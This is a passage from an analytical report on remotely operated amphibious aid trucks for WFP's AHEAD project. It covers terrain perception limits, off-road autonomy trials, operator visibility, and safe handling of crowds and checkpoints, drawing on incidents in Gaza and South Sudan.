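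The computer then gives each square a cost and a maximum speed. Triest and colleagues' software learns the costs from a skilled driver. It plans a path, compares it with the driver's, raises the cost of squares that only its own path crossed, and lowers the cost of squares that only the driver crossed. Once trained, it tries out many possible paths and picks the one with the lowest score:

score = sum of the costs along the path + K × distance left to the goal

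K sets the weight of progress relative to risk. The computer repeats the calculation about five times a second, or every 56 centimetres at 10 km/h.

In the example, suppose the software gives the grass strip a 90 percent chance of being harmless (a penalty of 1) and a 10 percent chance of hiding a ditch (a penalty of 20). The average penalty is 2.9. If the way round has a penalty of 5, the truck takes the grass strip and drives into the ditch. A more cautious planner uses conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst outcomes. For the worst 20 percent, the penalty is (10 × 20 + 10 × 1) ÷ 20 = 10.5, so the truck goes round. But if the software puts the chance of a ditch at only one percent, this average drops to 1.95 and the truck drives into the ditch. The cautious method therefore helps only when the software assigns a high enough probability to the hazard.

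Triest and colleagues tried this on a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a snowy 1.4 km course. Traffic cones, which did not appear in the training data, blocked the trail. The ordinary version planned a path through them, while the cautious version steered round them into the grass. Over the whole course, the safety operator intervened once with the cautious version, which hit nothing, and twice with the ordinary version, both times for collisions. These numbers are too small to show how much safer the cautious version is.

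### Water and mud

Neither cameras nor laser scanners can measure the depth of brown water. Stereo cameras may measure the distance to a reflection, such as that of a tree on the far bank. The operator also struggles to judge the depth. A camera 2.5 metres up views water 20 metres away at only seven degrees to the surface, and at that angle calm water reflects nearly half the light. From directly above, it reflects about two percent, so a drone can see into clear water far better, but mud blocks the view from any angle.

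Shallow water can be worse than deep water for a SHERP, which floats, because it may hide a log or wire that the truck would float over in deeper water. An echo sounder under the hull could measure the depth below the truck, but not ahead of it. A drone can help measure the current by hovering over the crossing and filming a floating leaf. If the leaf moves two metres in four seconds, the surface is flowing at half a metre per second.

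The strength of mud is also invisible. Cameras record its colour and laser scanners its shape, but a dry crust can look the same whether the ground below is firm or soft. The truck can measure how far its wheels slip once it is on the mud:

slip = 1 − (actual speed ÷ wheel speed)

If the wheels turn fast enough for 10 km/h but the truck moves at 5 km/h, the slip is 50 percent. The computer can react to slip sooner than a remote operator, who cannot feel the wheels spinning. It should stop the truck before the wheels dig in, and the operator can then reverse out. Slip gives some warning of worse mud ahead if the ground softens gradually, but none if the truck drops through a crust.

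### Holes and vegetation

Even a bare ditch is hard to detect from a distance. If a scanner 2.5 metres above the ground spreads 128 laser lines evenly over 40 degrees, only one line falls into a ditch one metre wide that is 20 metres away. About four lines fall into it at ten metres, and about twelve at five metres. An operator with half a second of delay needs 6.1 metres to stop from 10 km/h, and so has little time to start braking after the scanner clearly detects the ditch. If grass covers the ditch, the truck may not detect it until a wheel drops in. A terrain model from the dry season, when the grass was short, may show what the truck's sensors miss.

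The opposite mistake is to stop for harmless plants. Wimmer and colleagues reduce it by using the labels to correct the height map. Where the image model recognises grass, the software replaces the height of the grass top with its estimate of the ground height. Along the robot's track, this cut the number of squares that looked steeper than 45 degrees to about a tenth. Even so, 21 to 23 percent of the area the system marked as obstacles lay where the robot had just driven. The real share of false alarms could be higher, because the test counted every obstacle marked outside the robot's track as real. The test also did not measure how many obstacles the system missed.

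Missed obstacles are the greater danger, because software that removes grass from the map can also remove whatever is lying in it. *FLINT* (2026) illustrates the underlying error with a case where an operator had to take over because a robot was heading into high grass its software had misjudged. Near-infrared cameras may help, since living leaves reflect this light strongly and a dead log generally reflects less, but they can't see through the leaves.

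### Dirty lenses

A drop of muddy water can blur a large part of a camera's picture, and laser scanners may register dense dust or rain as a solid object. Radar works better in dust but gives a much coarser picture. Because training data for these conditions are scarce, *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) introduces a test track and a dataset for poor visibility off the road.

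An unoccupied SHERP has no driver to wipe its cameras and scanners, so it needs washers or air jets to clean them. The computer can detect a dirty lens because the dirt stays in the same place in the picture while the scenery moves. It should then clean the lens and slow or stop the truck, depending on what the other sensors still cover.

### People sitting, lying or half hidden

A system that only checks whether the truck can drive over something is dangerous near people. Wimmer and colleagues divide the space above the ground by height and treat low objects as ground that a robot can usually cross. If engineers set the height limit at one metre, which a SHERP can climb, a sitting adult or a standing small child would fall below it. The truck therefore needs separate software that detects people and stops the truck whatever the map shows.

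Image models recognise people well in off-road tests, with scores of 86 and 92 percent in two entries to a 2026 contest. But those scores are based on pixels, so one person close to the camera affects them more than several in the distance. The contest reports also do not give separate results for people who are lying down or partly hidden.

An added heat camera would work worst in the middle of the day. In places as hot as South Sudan, the ground can then be about as warm as human skin, so a person may barely stand out from it. The camera would help more at night or in the early morning.

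### Why mines are a separate problem

A buried mine may leave nothing on the surface for a camera or laser scanner to detect, and training the detection software on more pictures will not change that. Finding such a mine requires an instrument that senses below the surface. A metal detector has to pass close over the mine and may miss one with little metal, while wet clay weakens the signal of ground-penetrating radar. Both methods are slow, and floods can move mines onto ground already cleared.

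Good off-road driving software doesn't solve the problem of mines. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes an October 2025 mine-clearing demonstration in which the US Army used a self-driving tracked vehicle. The vehicle carried a rocket that pulls a line of explosives across a minefield to blast a path. The software drove the vehicle but did not find the mines. For an aid truck, planners have to judge before departure where there may be mines, using clearance records and local knowledge, and avoid any stretch they have reason to suspect.

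### What the training pictures contain

An image model learns to label pixels from pictures in which people have already labelled every pixel. *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues, 2023) presents 10,000 such pictures from Germany, each with a matching laser scan. Of the 64 labels used, twelve are for vegetation, one is for water and none is for mud. Vegetation, terrain and sky make up almost 90 percent of the pixels, while signs, people, water and animals together make up 0.4 percent.

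*Excavating in the Wild* (Hagmanns, Mortimer and colleagues, 2024) added GOOSE-Ex, a set of 5,000 labelled pictures taken from an excavator and a walking robot, also in Germany. Two models trained only on GOOSE scored 7 and 15 percent on the new pictures across the detailed labels. After further training on GOOSE-Ex, they scored 47 and 44 percent. The models are old by now, but the size of the drop is a warning, because the country was the same and only the machines, camera positions and sites had changed.

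The score here is intersection over union:

score = pixels labelled correctly ÷ (pixels that show the thing or that the model labelled as the thing)

This measure is strict. A model that marks the right amount of water but puts a third of it in the wrong place scores 50 percent.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry in the 2026 GOOSE contest, which used both datasets. That entry scored 75.4 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for the organisers' baseline. The winner scored 76.6 percent, according to *GOOSE-M2F* (Lingam, Sulake and Machara, 2026), which describes the third-placed entry. The 2025 winner, described in *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (Hsu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), scored 84.8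 percent, but that contest had only nine broad categories and no detailed labels.

The average hides a large difference between common and rare things. Wang (2026), in *SAM3 Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation*, and Pascual-Hernández, Calvo-Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, give results by category for the entries in fourth and fifth place:

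| Category | Wang | Pascual-Hernández and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Terrain | 88.8% | 91.1% |
| People | 91.6% | 85.8% |
| Water | 47.3% | 58.8% |
| Animals | 28.4% | 26.9% |

The third-placed entry scored only 33.9 percent for water, so today's models are still poor at recognising water, which an amphibious truck encounters on most trips. The high vegetation score doesn't show that a model can tell grass from tree trunks, because the category includes both. Wang's model often confused one kind of vegetation with another, and the difference matters when driving a truck.

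Some of the accuracy comes from methods too slow for driving. Lingam and colleagues' full method takes about twelve times as long as a single pass over the picture. But speed is not the main obstacle, because the second-placed team's best single model lost only about 1.5 points without averaging over resized and mirrored copies.

Few datasets focus on people away from roads. DFKI, a German AI research centre, made two small ones, OPEDD for detecting pedestrians and OFFSED for labelling whole scenes. Hagmanns and colleagues count OFFSED among the early datasets that lack the size and variety to train models for other vehicles. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a larger general dataset, ORAD-3D, and describes most earlier datasets as limited in scale.

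### Taking a German model to South Sudan

The 2026 contest tested its models on pictures from the same four camera set-ups that had supplied the training data. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would work in South Sudan, where the soil, plants, houses and animals are different. In the Sudd, a wetland in South Sudan, mats of floating plants cover open water. A model trained on German meadows could label these mats as grass and mark a river as a field on the truck's map, and the truck would drive into the water.

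A general-purpose model may not fix this. SAM3 is a large image model that finds objects from a text description. When Wang used it to search for "water" in off-road pictures, it marked almost every textured area.

Local data are the better remedy, and WFP is well placed to collect them. Triest and colleagues trained their system on roughly four hours of skilled driving without labelling any pictures by hand. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learned to judge terrain from above using satellite images, other map data and 1,130 km of recorded tracks from human drivers. A SHERP with a driver covers 600 km in 15 round trips on a 20 km leg, so two such deliveries would produce as much. DARPA's programme manager says that retraining its off-road software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks.

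Such recordings mostly train the software on where a good driver goes. They include few examples of a truck falling into a ditch and, presumably, none of a truck hitting a person. WFP would still need staged pictures, taken with consent, of people lying or sitting in local vegetation, and a test of the software on routes not used in its training.

*AnyTraverse* (2025) describes a system that calls a human operator when its confidence is low or the scene looks new. Its field tests included one with an all-terrain vehicle in a forest nursery in Bhopal, India. The system called less often as it adapted to its surroundings. This approach would help with an unfamiliar plant, but not with a ditch hidden under ordinary-looking grass, because nothing in the picture would look new.

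### How well vehicles drive themselves off the road

The strongest evidence comes from RACER, an off-road programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2021. NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) reports that in 2022 a RACER vehicle was already crossing fields of high grass while steering round trees and ditches. The vehicle also avoided lakes, which aid trucks often can't do.

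The trade publication Army Technology reports that RACER vehicles covered 395.8 km of the Mojave Desert in 24.6 hours in March 2023. That is an average of 16 km/h. Late that year, they drove more than 240 km in Texas with nobody on board, at up to 48 km/h. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) says the ground included thick vegetation, ditches and creek crossings, and that the teams had not practised there or seen data from the area. The vehicles did equally well at night. In November 2025, soldiers used them for long-range scouting in a live exercise in California.

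These results show that software can drive without roads. The average speed in the Mojave was higher than the 10 km/h assumed for a SHERP, and each run in Texas covered 5 to 16 km, as long as the last leg of many aid deliveries.

How often people had to step in is less clear. For the first phase, DARPA hoped for no more than one intervention every two kilometres, which would mean up to ten on a 20 km leg. Its accounts of the later trials do not give the actual rate. Some smaller studies do:

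| Trial | Distance | Speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER, Mojave Desert, March 2023 | 395.8 km | 16 km/h on average | Not given |
| RACER, Texas, late 2023 | Over 240 km | Up to 48 km/h | Not given |
| Triest and colleagues, snowy course, cautious version | 1.4 km | 16 km/h on average | 1 (0.7 per km) |
| Wimmer and colleagues, Warthog robot | 0.98 km | About 4 to 5 km/h | 0 |
| Wimmer and colleagues, Mercator robot | 0.80 km | About 4 to 5 km/h | 8 (10 per km) |
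| Wimmer and colleagues, Artus robot | 0.18 km | About 4 to 5 km/h | 2 (11 per km) |

The three Alpine robots ran the same perception software on overlapping sets of routes. Unlike the Warthog, the Mercator could not turn on the spot, and it got stuck behind bushes. The Artus was narrow and top-heavy, so the operators twice had to slow it down to stop it tipping over. An intervention rate therefore depends on both the vehicle and its software, and a rate from another vehicle cannot be applied to the SHERP.

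One kilometre without an intervention also proves little. A robot that needed an average of three interventions per kilometre, at random points, would still finish about one kilometre in 20 without any. At the rate of Triest and colleagues' best version, a 20 km leg would need about 14 interventions. An operator who is watching could manage that, but a truck with no operator to call on could not.

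The counts also depend on what each team includes. Triest and colleagues count imminent collisions and a lack of progress. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) also counts cases where the vehicle commits to a dead end. *FLINT* separates brief corrections at sharp turns from takeovers after the software has misjudged the ground. The same distinction would be useful in AHEAD's trials, since a truck that needs help at a junction is less worrying than one that heads for a ditch.

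A map that shows what lies beyond the range of the truck's sensors can prevent many dead ends. Viswanath and colleagues tested their overhead terrain map on seven routes at two sites and found that it cut interventions by about 85 percent compared with a robot that relied on its own sensors alone. This is encouraging for AHEAD, whose planners already prepare a route from above.

The next trials are closer to AHEAD's purpose. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reports that the army plans to test supply robots at Camp Ripley in Minnesota. None of the trials described here took a vehicle through floodwater, a settlement or a crowd. They support letting software drive on dry, open, empty stretches while an operator watches, but they provide almost no evidence for letting it drive on a riverbank or in a village.

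### What the operator can and cannot see

The operator sees the ground less well than a driver in the cab would. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 94-degree view, a branch five centimetres thick, lying in water 20 metres away, is only about three pixels wide, and video compression may blur it into the water. Software on the truck uses the picture before compression, so it may detect a branch that the operator cannot see on the screen.

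Extra cameras widen the view, but the operator can't look in every direction at once. Depth is hard to judge on a flat screen, so a shallow rut and a deep one may look alike. The camera also tilts with the truck, so on a slope the ground just in front can look level while the truck is leaning dangerously. This is another reason to have a tilt gauge on the screen.

The software can also show the operator how it has assessed the ground. Feng and colleagues compare several ways to do this. A simple overlay of safe and unsafe areas needs little bandwidth but does not show how serious a danger is. A detailed cost map shows more but can overwhelm the operator. For AHEAD, a few warnings with reasons, such as "no ground visible under grass", would probably be more useful than colouring the whole screen.

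People are better than software at using indirect clues. A cow standing in water up to its belly shows roughly how deep the water is. Fresh footprints suggest that the ground will bear a person, though not necessarily a truck. A straight line of unusually green grass suggests a ditch. Feng and colleagues also consider people better at judging dangers that depend on the circumstances. They note that experienced operators predict more accurately how a vehicle will behave on the ground.

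The following division is inferred from these strengths and weaknesses, and is not a published DLR procedure:

| Hazard | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steep slope or risk of tipping | Software limits the speed and warns the operator | It measures tilt, which the operator cannot feel |
| Spinning wheels | Software stops the truck, the operator chooses the way out | It detects slip sooner, but the way out depends on the surroundings |
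| Person in front of the truck | Software brakes, the operator decides when to move again | Braking cannot wait for the radio link |
| Tall grass or reeds | The operator, at walking pace and with a drone overhead | The sensors cannot show what lies underneath |
| Entering and leaving water | The operator, using fresh drone pictures | Models recognise water poorly, and no sensor on the truck measures the current ahead |
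| Dry, open ground with nobody near | Software, while the operator watches | Field trials support it |
| Mines | Planners and clearance teams, before the trip | Neither the operator nor the truck's sensors can see them |

The software should therefore slow the truck before it reaches the tall grass beside the flooded channel and alert the operator that it cannot detect the ground. The operator can then send the drone ahead, or take the longer route over the trampled grass after checking that whoever trampled it has left.

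## Meeting a crowd and handing over the food

Unlike a ditch or a log, a crowd can move while the operator is thinking. Hungry people may surround the truck and start unloading it before anyone in the control room has decided what to do.

The best-documented meetings between aid trucks and hungry crowds happened in Gaza, where drivers took ordinary lorries along crowded roads during a war. Gaza is an extreme case, because AHEAD's planned destinations are mostly villages cut off by floods, with far fewer people. But the accounts from Gaza are detailed enough to show what drivers could see, what choices they had and what killed people.

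### Aid convoys in Gaza

UN2720, the UN mechanism that tracks aid for Gaza, counts a truck as intercepted whether hungry people take its cargo peacefully or armed people take it by force. UN2720's *Monthly Infographic May* (2025) lists 212 of 330 trucks as intercepted that month, and UN2720 (2025) lists 1,043 of 1,090 for June. After the October 2025 ceasefire, the Israeli news agency TPS-IL (2025) counted 110 of 981 in the UN's data, or 11 percent.

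The ceasefire brought less fighting and more food at the same time, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The UN considers the food supply decisive. It said in OPB's *A Palestinian describes 15 minutes of terror trying to get food* (2025) that attacks on its trucks virtually stop when enough aid gets in.

Delays also draw crowds. WFP USA's *WFP Food Trucks Keep Moving Inside Gaza as Hunger Deepens* (2025) reports that in one week of July 2025, loaded convoys typically had to wait for permission to move, some for as long as 46 hours, while people gathered along the few permitted routes. CNN's *Under attack from all sides, armed clans try to protect aid*, by Dahman, Kourdi and Kottasová, describes a convoy that spent two and a half hours at a checkpoint before tens of thousands of people met it on the road and emptied every truck.

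Most drivers who meet a crowd stop. "Our instructions are to stop, because we don't want to run anyone over," Anas Rabea told the Associated Press in a report carried by Newsday (2025). People had climbed over his cargo and windows until he could not see. They stripped the truck, and a few hundred metres further on an armed gang searched it and took the bag of flour he had saved for himself. He did not mention his truck hurting anyone. On the night before 10 June 2025, hungry civilians stopped and unloaded an entire WFP convoy of 59 trucks carrying 930 tonnes of flour. The UN (2025) reported relief and gratitude among the civilians.

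Trucks killed people when they moved with a crowd around them. A patient describes one case in *Palestine*, by Médecins Sans Frontières. On 25 July 2025 he was sitting on the ground near the Zikim crossing when a truck slowed down for the crowd. He says Israeli soldiers forced the driver to keep going, but the driver tried to reverse out instead. The truck killed the seven young men beside him and ran over one of his legs. The driver could hardly have seen people sitting behind a loaded truck, and stopping, the only safe choice, meant disobeying armed soldiers.

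Gunfire put drivers in a similar position before dawn on 29 February 2024, when more than 100 people died around a convoy on Gaza's coastal road, according to the territory's health ministry. The Israeli military's review, reproduced by the monitoring group Airwars, puts the crowd at about 12,000 and attributes serious harm to a stampede and to trucks running people over. It also says soldiers fired at suspects who approached them. Khader Al Za'anoun, a Palestinian journalist who was there, said trucks had hit most of the dead, but that the chaos began only when soldiers opened fire. *Dying for a bag of flour*, a CNN report by Polglase, Mahmood and colleagues, describes a video in which gunfire is audible from 4:22 a.m., seven minutes before the military says the convoy began to cross the checkpoint. Whatever the order of events, the drivers were among thousands of people in the dark, with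 shots nearby, and would stay under fire if they stopped or hit people if they drove on.

When a truck meets a crowd, an empty cab could save people outside the truck as well as the driver. An operator in a container would have had an equally poor view, but would not have had to escape bullets or face a soldier at the window, and so could have left the truck standing.

WFP's *Gaza Convoy Incident Statement* reports that on 20 July 2025 a 25-truck convoy met a large crowd just past the last checkpoint, and that Israeli tanks and snipers fired on the people around it. WFP (2025) gave a provisional count of more than 80 casualties and over 600 injuries. WFP had received assurances that no armed forces would be near the route. Once the convoy was on the road, its drivers could do nothing about the shooting, however well they drove, so the decision that mattered was whether to send it.

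Trucks can also fall on people. In early August 2025, 20 people died in central Gaza when at least one aid truck overturned. Gaza's civil defence agency told AFP that the truck had been on an unsafe, previously bombed road (RNZ, 2025). According to Ara's *At least 20 dead when food trucks overturn on crowds in Gaza* (2025), people climbed onto trucks on very bumpy roads, the drivers lost control and four trucks overturned. AAP's *At least 20 killed in Gaza as aid truck overturns* left open whether the crowd had tipped the truck. A SHERP can also tip over when people climb on it. Ten people weighing 60 kg each would add 600 kg at roof height, a quarter of the empty vehicle's weight, so an operator who sees anyone climb up should stop, preferably before the ground starts to slope.

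### An ambush and a looted convoy in South Sudan

In South Sudan, however, where the flooded plains are AHEAD's own model case, armed men ambushed five of WFP's amphibious vehicles in Jonglei State on 19 December 2021. They sprayed the vehicles with bullets, killing one contracted aid worker and injuring another. The vehicles had clear humanitarian markings, and the crew were returning from delivering food in Tindiir.

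The reports do not describe what the drivers saw before the first shots. There was no crowd, and an ambush leaves little time to make a choice. This ambush is the clearest documented case for sending these vehicles with nobody on board, because it killed a person when there was little food left to steal.

The second case, a boat convoy, shows how far a promise of safe passage can be trusted. Between 30 January and 1 February 2026, armed youths in Baliet County repeatedly attacked 12 boats carrying more than 1,500 tonnes of food. WFP says local people then looted the cargo overnight, although the authorities had guaranteed its safety. According to News Central's *WFP Halts Aid in South Sudan After Convoy Attacks*, the county commissioner told AFP that the youths first seized one boat, then came back for the other eleven and overpowered the security forces.

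The county government had agreed to the passage, but the young men along the river evidently had not. A planner therefore needs agreement from the people who can stop the truck. If that agreement fails, the team loses one small load and can cancel the next trip.

### Three hundred people around one truck

Suppose 300 people surround a stopped SHERP. Geo News reports that AHEAD's truck is 2.8 metres tall, which fits the N 1200 model. The manufacturer, SHERP, lists that model as 4.0 metres long and 2.5 metres wide.

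At four people per square metre, 300 people fill 75 square metres. If they spread evenly around the truck to a depth w, the area they cover consists of strips along the four sides plus rounded corners:

2 × (4.0 + 2.5) × w + π × w² = 75

This gives a ring 3.2 metres deep. People at this density stand about half a metre apart, so the ring has six or seven rows. If all 1,000 people in the village from the tonnage example came, the ring would be about seven metres deep.

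The truck would need a strip 2.5 metres wide and 3.2 metres long to drive straight out, and about 32 people are standing there. A SHERP can turn on the spot, but its corners then swing 1.1 metres beyond its sides, through the first two rows of people.

The operator would see mostly heads. From a camera at the edge of the roof, 2.5 metres up, an adult in the third row hides everything below about 1.4 metres in the fourth, so the operator couldn't see a child standing there or anyone who had fallen. A roof camera also can't see under the truck, where about 60 centimetres of clearance leaves enough room for a person to crawl or fall. People who climb up may cover the lenses, as they covered Rabea's windows.

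### Why the people in front cannot step back

Four people per square metre is crowded, but most people can still shift their feet. John Fruin, an American engineer who studied crowd disasters, wrote in 1993 that at about seven per square metre a crowd behaves almost like a fluid. Shock waves through the crowd can then lift people off their feet and carry them three metres or more.

Pressure builds from row to row. If each person leans forward with a force of 50 newtons (an assumed figure, about the weight of five kilograms), someone in front with five people behind takes 250 newtons, like a 25-kilogram sack pressing on the chest. In the open, that person would stumble forward and the pressure would ease, but here the truck is in the way. Fruin found that most people who die in crowds suffocate under such pressure and few are trampled.

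The people at the back cannot see this happening. They see a truck with food and others getting to it first, so they press forward. Someone in the front row cannot get away from a wheel until the second row moves, the second row cannot move until the third does, and so on to the edge of the crowd. A shout may not carry that far. Blowing the horn can make things worse, because people at the back may think the truck is about to leave.

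The safest time to deal with a crowd is before it surrounds the truck. Once it has, the people at the outer edge have to move back first, because the truck cannot push people outwards from the middle without hurting someone.

### Why a robot freezes

A cautious planner moves a vehicle only where it predicts free space. People walk at about one metre per second, so in two seconds a person could be anywhere within two metres of where they are now. When the software draws a circle of that radius around each of 20 people, the circles overlap and no path remains. *HiCrowd* (2026) calls this the freezing robot problem, in which the robot finds no safe motion and gets stuck in the crowd. In the ring around the SHERP, the nearest people are within arm's reach, so the planner would not move the vehicle at all.

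The usual remedy is software that predicts people will make room. In a 2015 study of 488 runs in a university cafeteria, Pete Trautman and colleagues found that their cooperative planner did about as well as a person driving the robot remotely, at densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simple reactive planner failed at densities above 0.55 people per square metre.

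The ring of people around the aid truck is five times as dense as the busiest of those conditions. The diners also wanted to get past the robot, whereas hungry people want to reach the truck. Nobody tested a remote driver at that density, so the experiment doesn't show that one would cope better.

*HiCrowd* instead has the robot join people who are already going the right way. One part of the software picks a point to follow within a suitable group of pedestrians, and another tracks that point while avoiding collisions over the next few moments. The robot moved through dense streams of visitors in a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining. A crowd closing in on a food truck has no such stream, because everyone is heading for the truck. The approach might work when people disperse after taking the food, but by then waiting would do little harm.

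It is also hard to tell how far these results would carry over. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities in simulation or test the robot at densities beyond those used in development.

Creeping forward relies on everyone getting out of the way of a truck that, fully loaded, puts about 900 kg on each wheel. Suppose each of the 32 people in front of the SHERP has a 99 percent chance of getting clear, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.99³², or 72 percent, so the truck would reach somebody in more than one attempt in four. In reality the chances are linked, because one person who can't move can block others. At the SHERP's lowest speed, 2 km/h, an operator with half a second of delay and one second of reaction time needs 0.9 metres to stop, which is almost two rows of people. An automatic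 brake needs about 0.2 metres, but only if its sensors can still pick out a person in the crush.

So the planner that freezes is right, and the same rule should bind the operator.

### Robotaxis in crowds and the Cruise collision

Robotaxis, which carry passengers in several cities without a driver, also stop when people block them. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise one. On 10 February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in the city's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo robotaxi. People smashed its windows, and somebody threw in a firework that burned it out. Protesters in Los Angeles set fire to several more Waymo cars in June 2025.

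In the Chinatown case the company lost a car and nobody died, and it is right to put lives before the vehicle. But anyone who learns that such a vehicle stops for people can use this to stop it. An aid truck that never pushes through a crowd will have the same weakness, so WFP would have to accept some robberies.

A vehicle that stops for people also has to start again safely. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the event as a side collision and pulled the car over, as programmed for such cases. The robotaxi dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping again. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later.

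Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had shown the woman's legs the whole time, but the software had failed to keep track of her. The car moved off without contacting Cruise's remote staff, who could have looked at that picture.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump on a busy street, but it was a mistake to do it without knowing where the injured person was. The operator of an aid truck in a crowd often won't know this either. After any contact, or whenever people have blocked the view of the ground around the wheels, the truck should therefore stay stopped until the operator has checked around it, just as it should after losing its link among people. The operator needs low cameras on the sides and underneath for this check, although a person who bends down and looks is more reliable.

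### What the operator can do

The operator's best choices come early, and most of them disappear once people are touching the truck.

Before the truck comes into sight, the drone can show how many people are waiting. An operator can estimate the crowd's density by counting heads in a patch five metres square. A count of 25 means one person per square metre, and 100 means four. The truck should then stop well short of the village, at a place agreed with its leaders, while someone there organises the crowd. Software can also count heads, probably faster than an operator, but it is much worse at judging whether young men running towards the truck are excited or armed and angry. An operator watching on a screen may also get this wrong.

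Turning back works only while the crowd is still far away. At 10 km/h the truck moves at 2.8 metres per second, so a person running at 4 metres per second would close a 50-metre gap in about 40 seconds. In water its top speed is 6 km/h, and a canoe could keep up. Driving away from hungry people may also anger them. Truck drivers in Gaza said that families who missed out on food threw stones at the trucks.

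A loudspeaker and a microphone would let the operator explain how much food there is, when the next load is due and why people should keep away from the wheels. Half a second of delay hardly matters in a conversation, but an operator from abroad is unlikely to speak Dinka or Nuer, two of the main languages of Jonglei. One member of the crew should therefore come from the area, or the operator should connect a local contact to the loudspeaker by phone. A recorded message can give instructions, but people who have waited for days will have questions it can't answer.

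If none of this works, the operator can let the crowd take the food. In Gaza the UN accepted that hungry people would take food from its trucks, as long as they were not violent. The operator of a SHERP would lock the brakes, switch off the engine, open the rear door and wait. The strongest people would get most of the food, and the crush would move to the door, but the vehicle would not run anyone over. The logistics officer should authorise this before departure, so that the operator does not creep forward to try to save a tonne of grain.

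Neither DLR nor WFP has published a procedure for crowds. The table is inferred from the incidents and limits above.

| Action | Software on the truck | Remote operator | Someone at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Brakes for anyone in its path | Spots a gathering in the drone's pictures and stops sooner | Explains by phone who is waiting and why |
| Turn back | Can follow its own track if nobody is on it | Judges whether people will chase it | Knows whether leaving would provoke them |
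| Sound the horn | Can warn one person on an open track | Judges whether people have room to move | Can move people without it |
| Speak to the crowd | Plays recorded instructions | Answers questions, given the right language | Is known to the people and can calm an argument |
| Give up the cargo | Holds the brakes | Decides and opens the door | Keeps people from crushing each other there |
| Drive off again | Cannot rule out a person underneath | Checks every camera | Looks under the truck |

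A remote operator does better than software when a decision depends on what people intend. But someone on the spot has to look under the truck, calm arguments and keep people in a queue.

That person takes on some of the danger that the driver avoids by not being in the cab. In Gaza, members of the Abu Mughsaib clan escorted aid trucks with firearms and sticks. One of them told Dahman and colleagues that Hamas had killed a member of the team and Israeli fire had injured two others. The clan's orders were to let civilians take a truck rather than confront them. The World Health Organization described a less dangerous approach in the same report. The agency works with community elders so that people know in advance that a shipment contains medical aid. For AHEAD, a contact should stay in the village, carry no weapon and have no duty to defend the cargo, so that the project does not just shift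 casualties from WFP's drivers to its local helpers.

### Getting through a checkpoint

Armed people at a checkpoint usually want to know who is travelling, what is in the truck and who allowed it. Dabanga's *WFP appeals for safe passage of aid convoys through Sudan* quotes a WFP official describing convoys that would pass "dozens and dozens of armed checkpoints". A truck driving only the last 50 km or less would pass fewer, but a single checkpoint can end the trip.

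A driver stopped by soldiers hands over papers, answers questions, opens the back and perhaps shares a cigarette. A remote operator can do some of this through a screen and a loudspeaker, and can unlock the door if the truck has a remote lock. But the soldiers can't check the operator's identity as they would a driver's, and they may not believe that the operator works for the World Food Programme.

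The truck's cameras film the soldiers, their weapons and their position, and send the footage to a container some kilometres away. Commanders may reasonably fear that an enemy will see the footage. The truck also carries a landing pad for drones, and armed groups in Sudan and elsewhere have learned to associate drones with attacks. A guard who sees an unfamiliar vehicle approaching with an empty cab could take it for a bomb.

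Planners can reduce these risks by telling the guards at every checkpoint what day and time the truck will arrive and what it looks like, and by agreeing with them when its cameras will be on. The operator should stop the truck at a distance and wait for somebody to wave it forward. At the first few crossings, a liaison worker the guards know should stand with them. If the commander refuses to allow this, the route is not suitable for an unoccupied truck.

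A long stop can be unsafe even when a convoy has permission to travel. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025) reports that attackers destroyed the cab of a WFP truck in North Kordofan in December 2025 and seriously injured its driver. The truck had stopped for repairs, and the convoy's route had clearance from all parties to the conflict.

### Unloading and sharing out the food

According to DLR, the people waiting on the far shore in the June 2024 demonstration opened the back of the truck and unloaded the sacks themselves. They were taking part in an exercise, so they had no reason to push. The demonstration showed that people can unload a truck that arrives with nobody on board, but it did not settle who decides which family gets which sack.

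With a small truck, that question comes up on the first day. The village of 1,000 people has about 167 households, assuming six people in each. A month's ration for one household is 90 kg, so a one-tonne load covers 11 of them. If those 11 collect everything while the others watch, the next truck will probably meet a crowd.

The village can lock the first loads in a store until there is enough for everybody, or give each household six kilograms from every load, about two days' food. The store would need a guard, and the small shares would require a queue for every load. If each household takes 30 seconds at a single table, handing out one load takes almost an hour and a half, and two loads a day take nearly three hours. Handing out both loads together would halve that time. Either way, people should know the schedule beforehand, because a household that trusts the next load to come has less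 reason to fight for this one.

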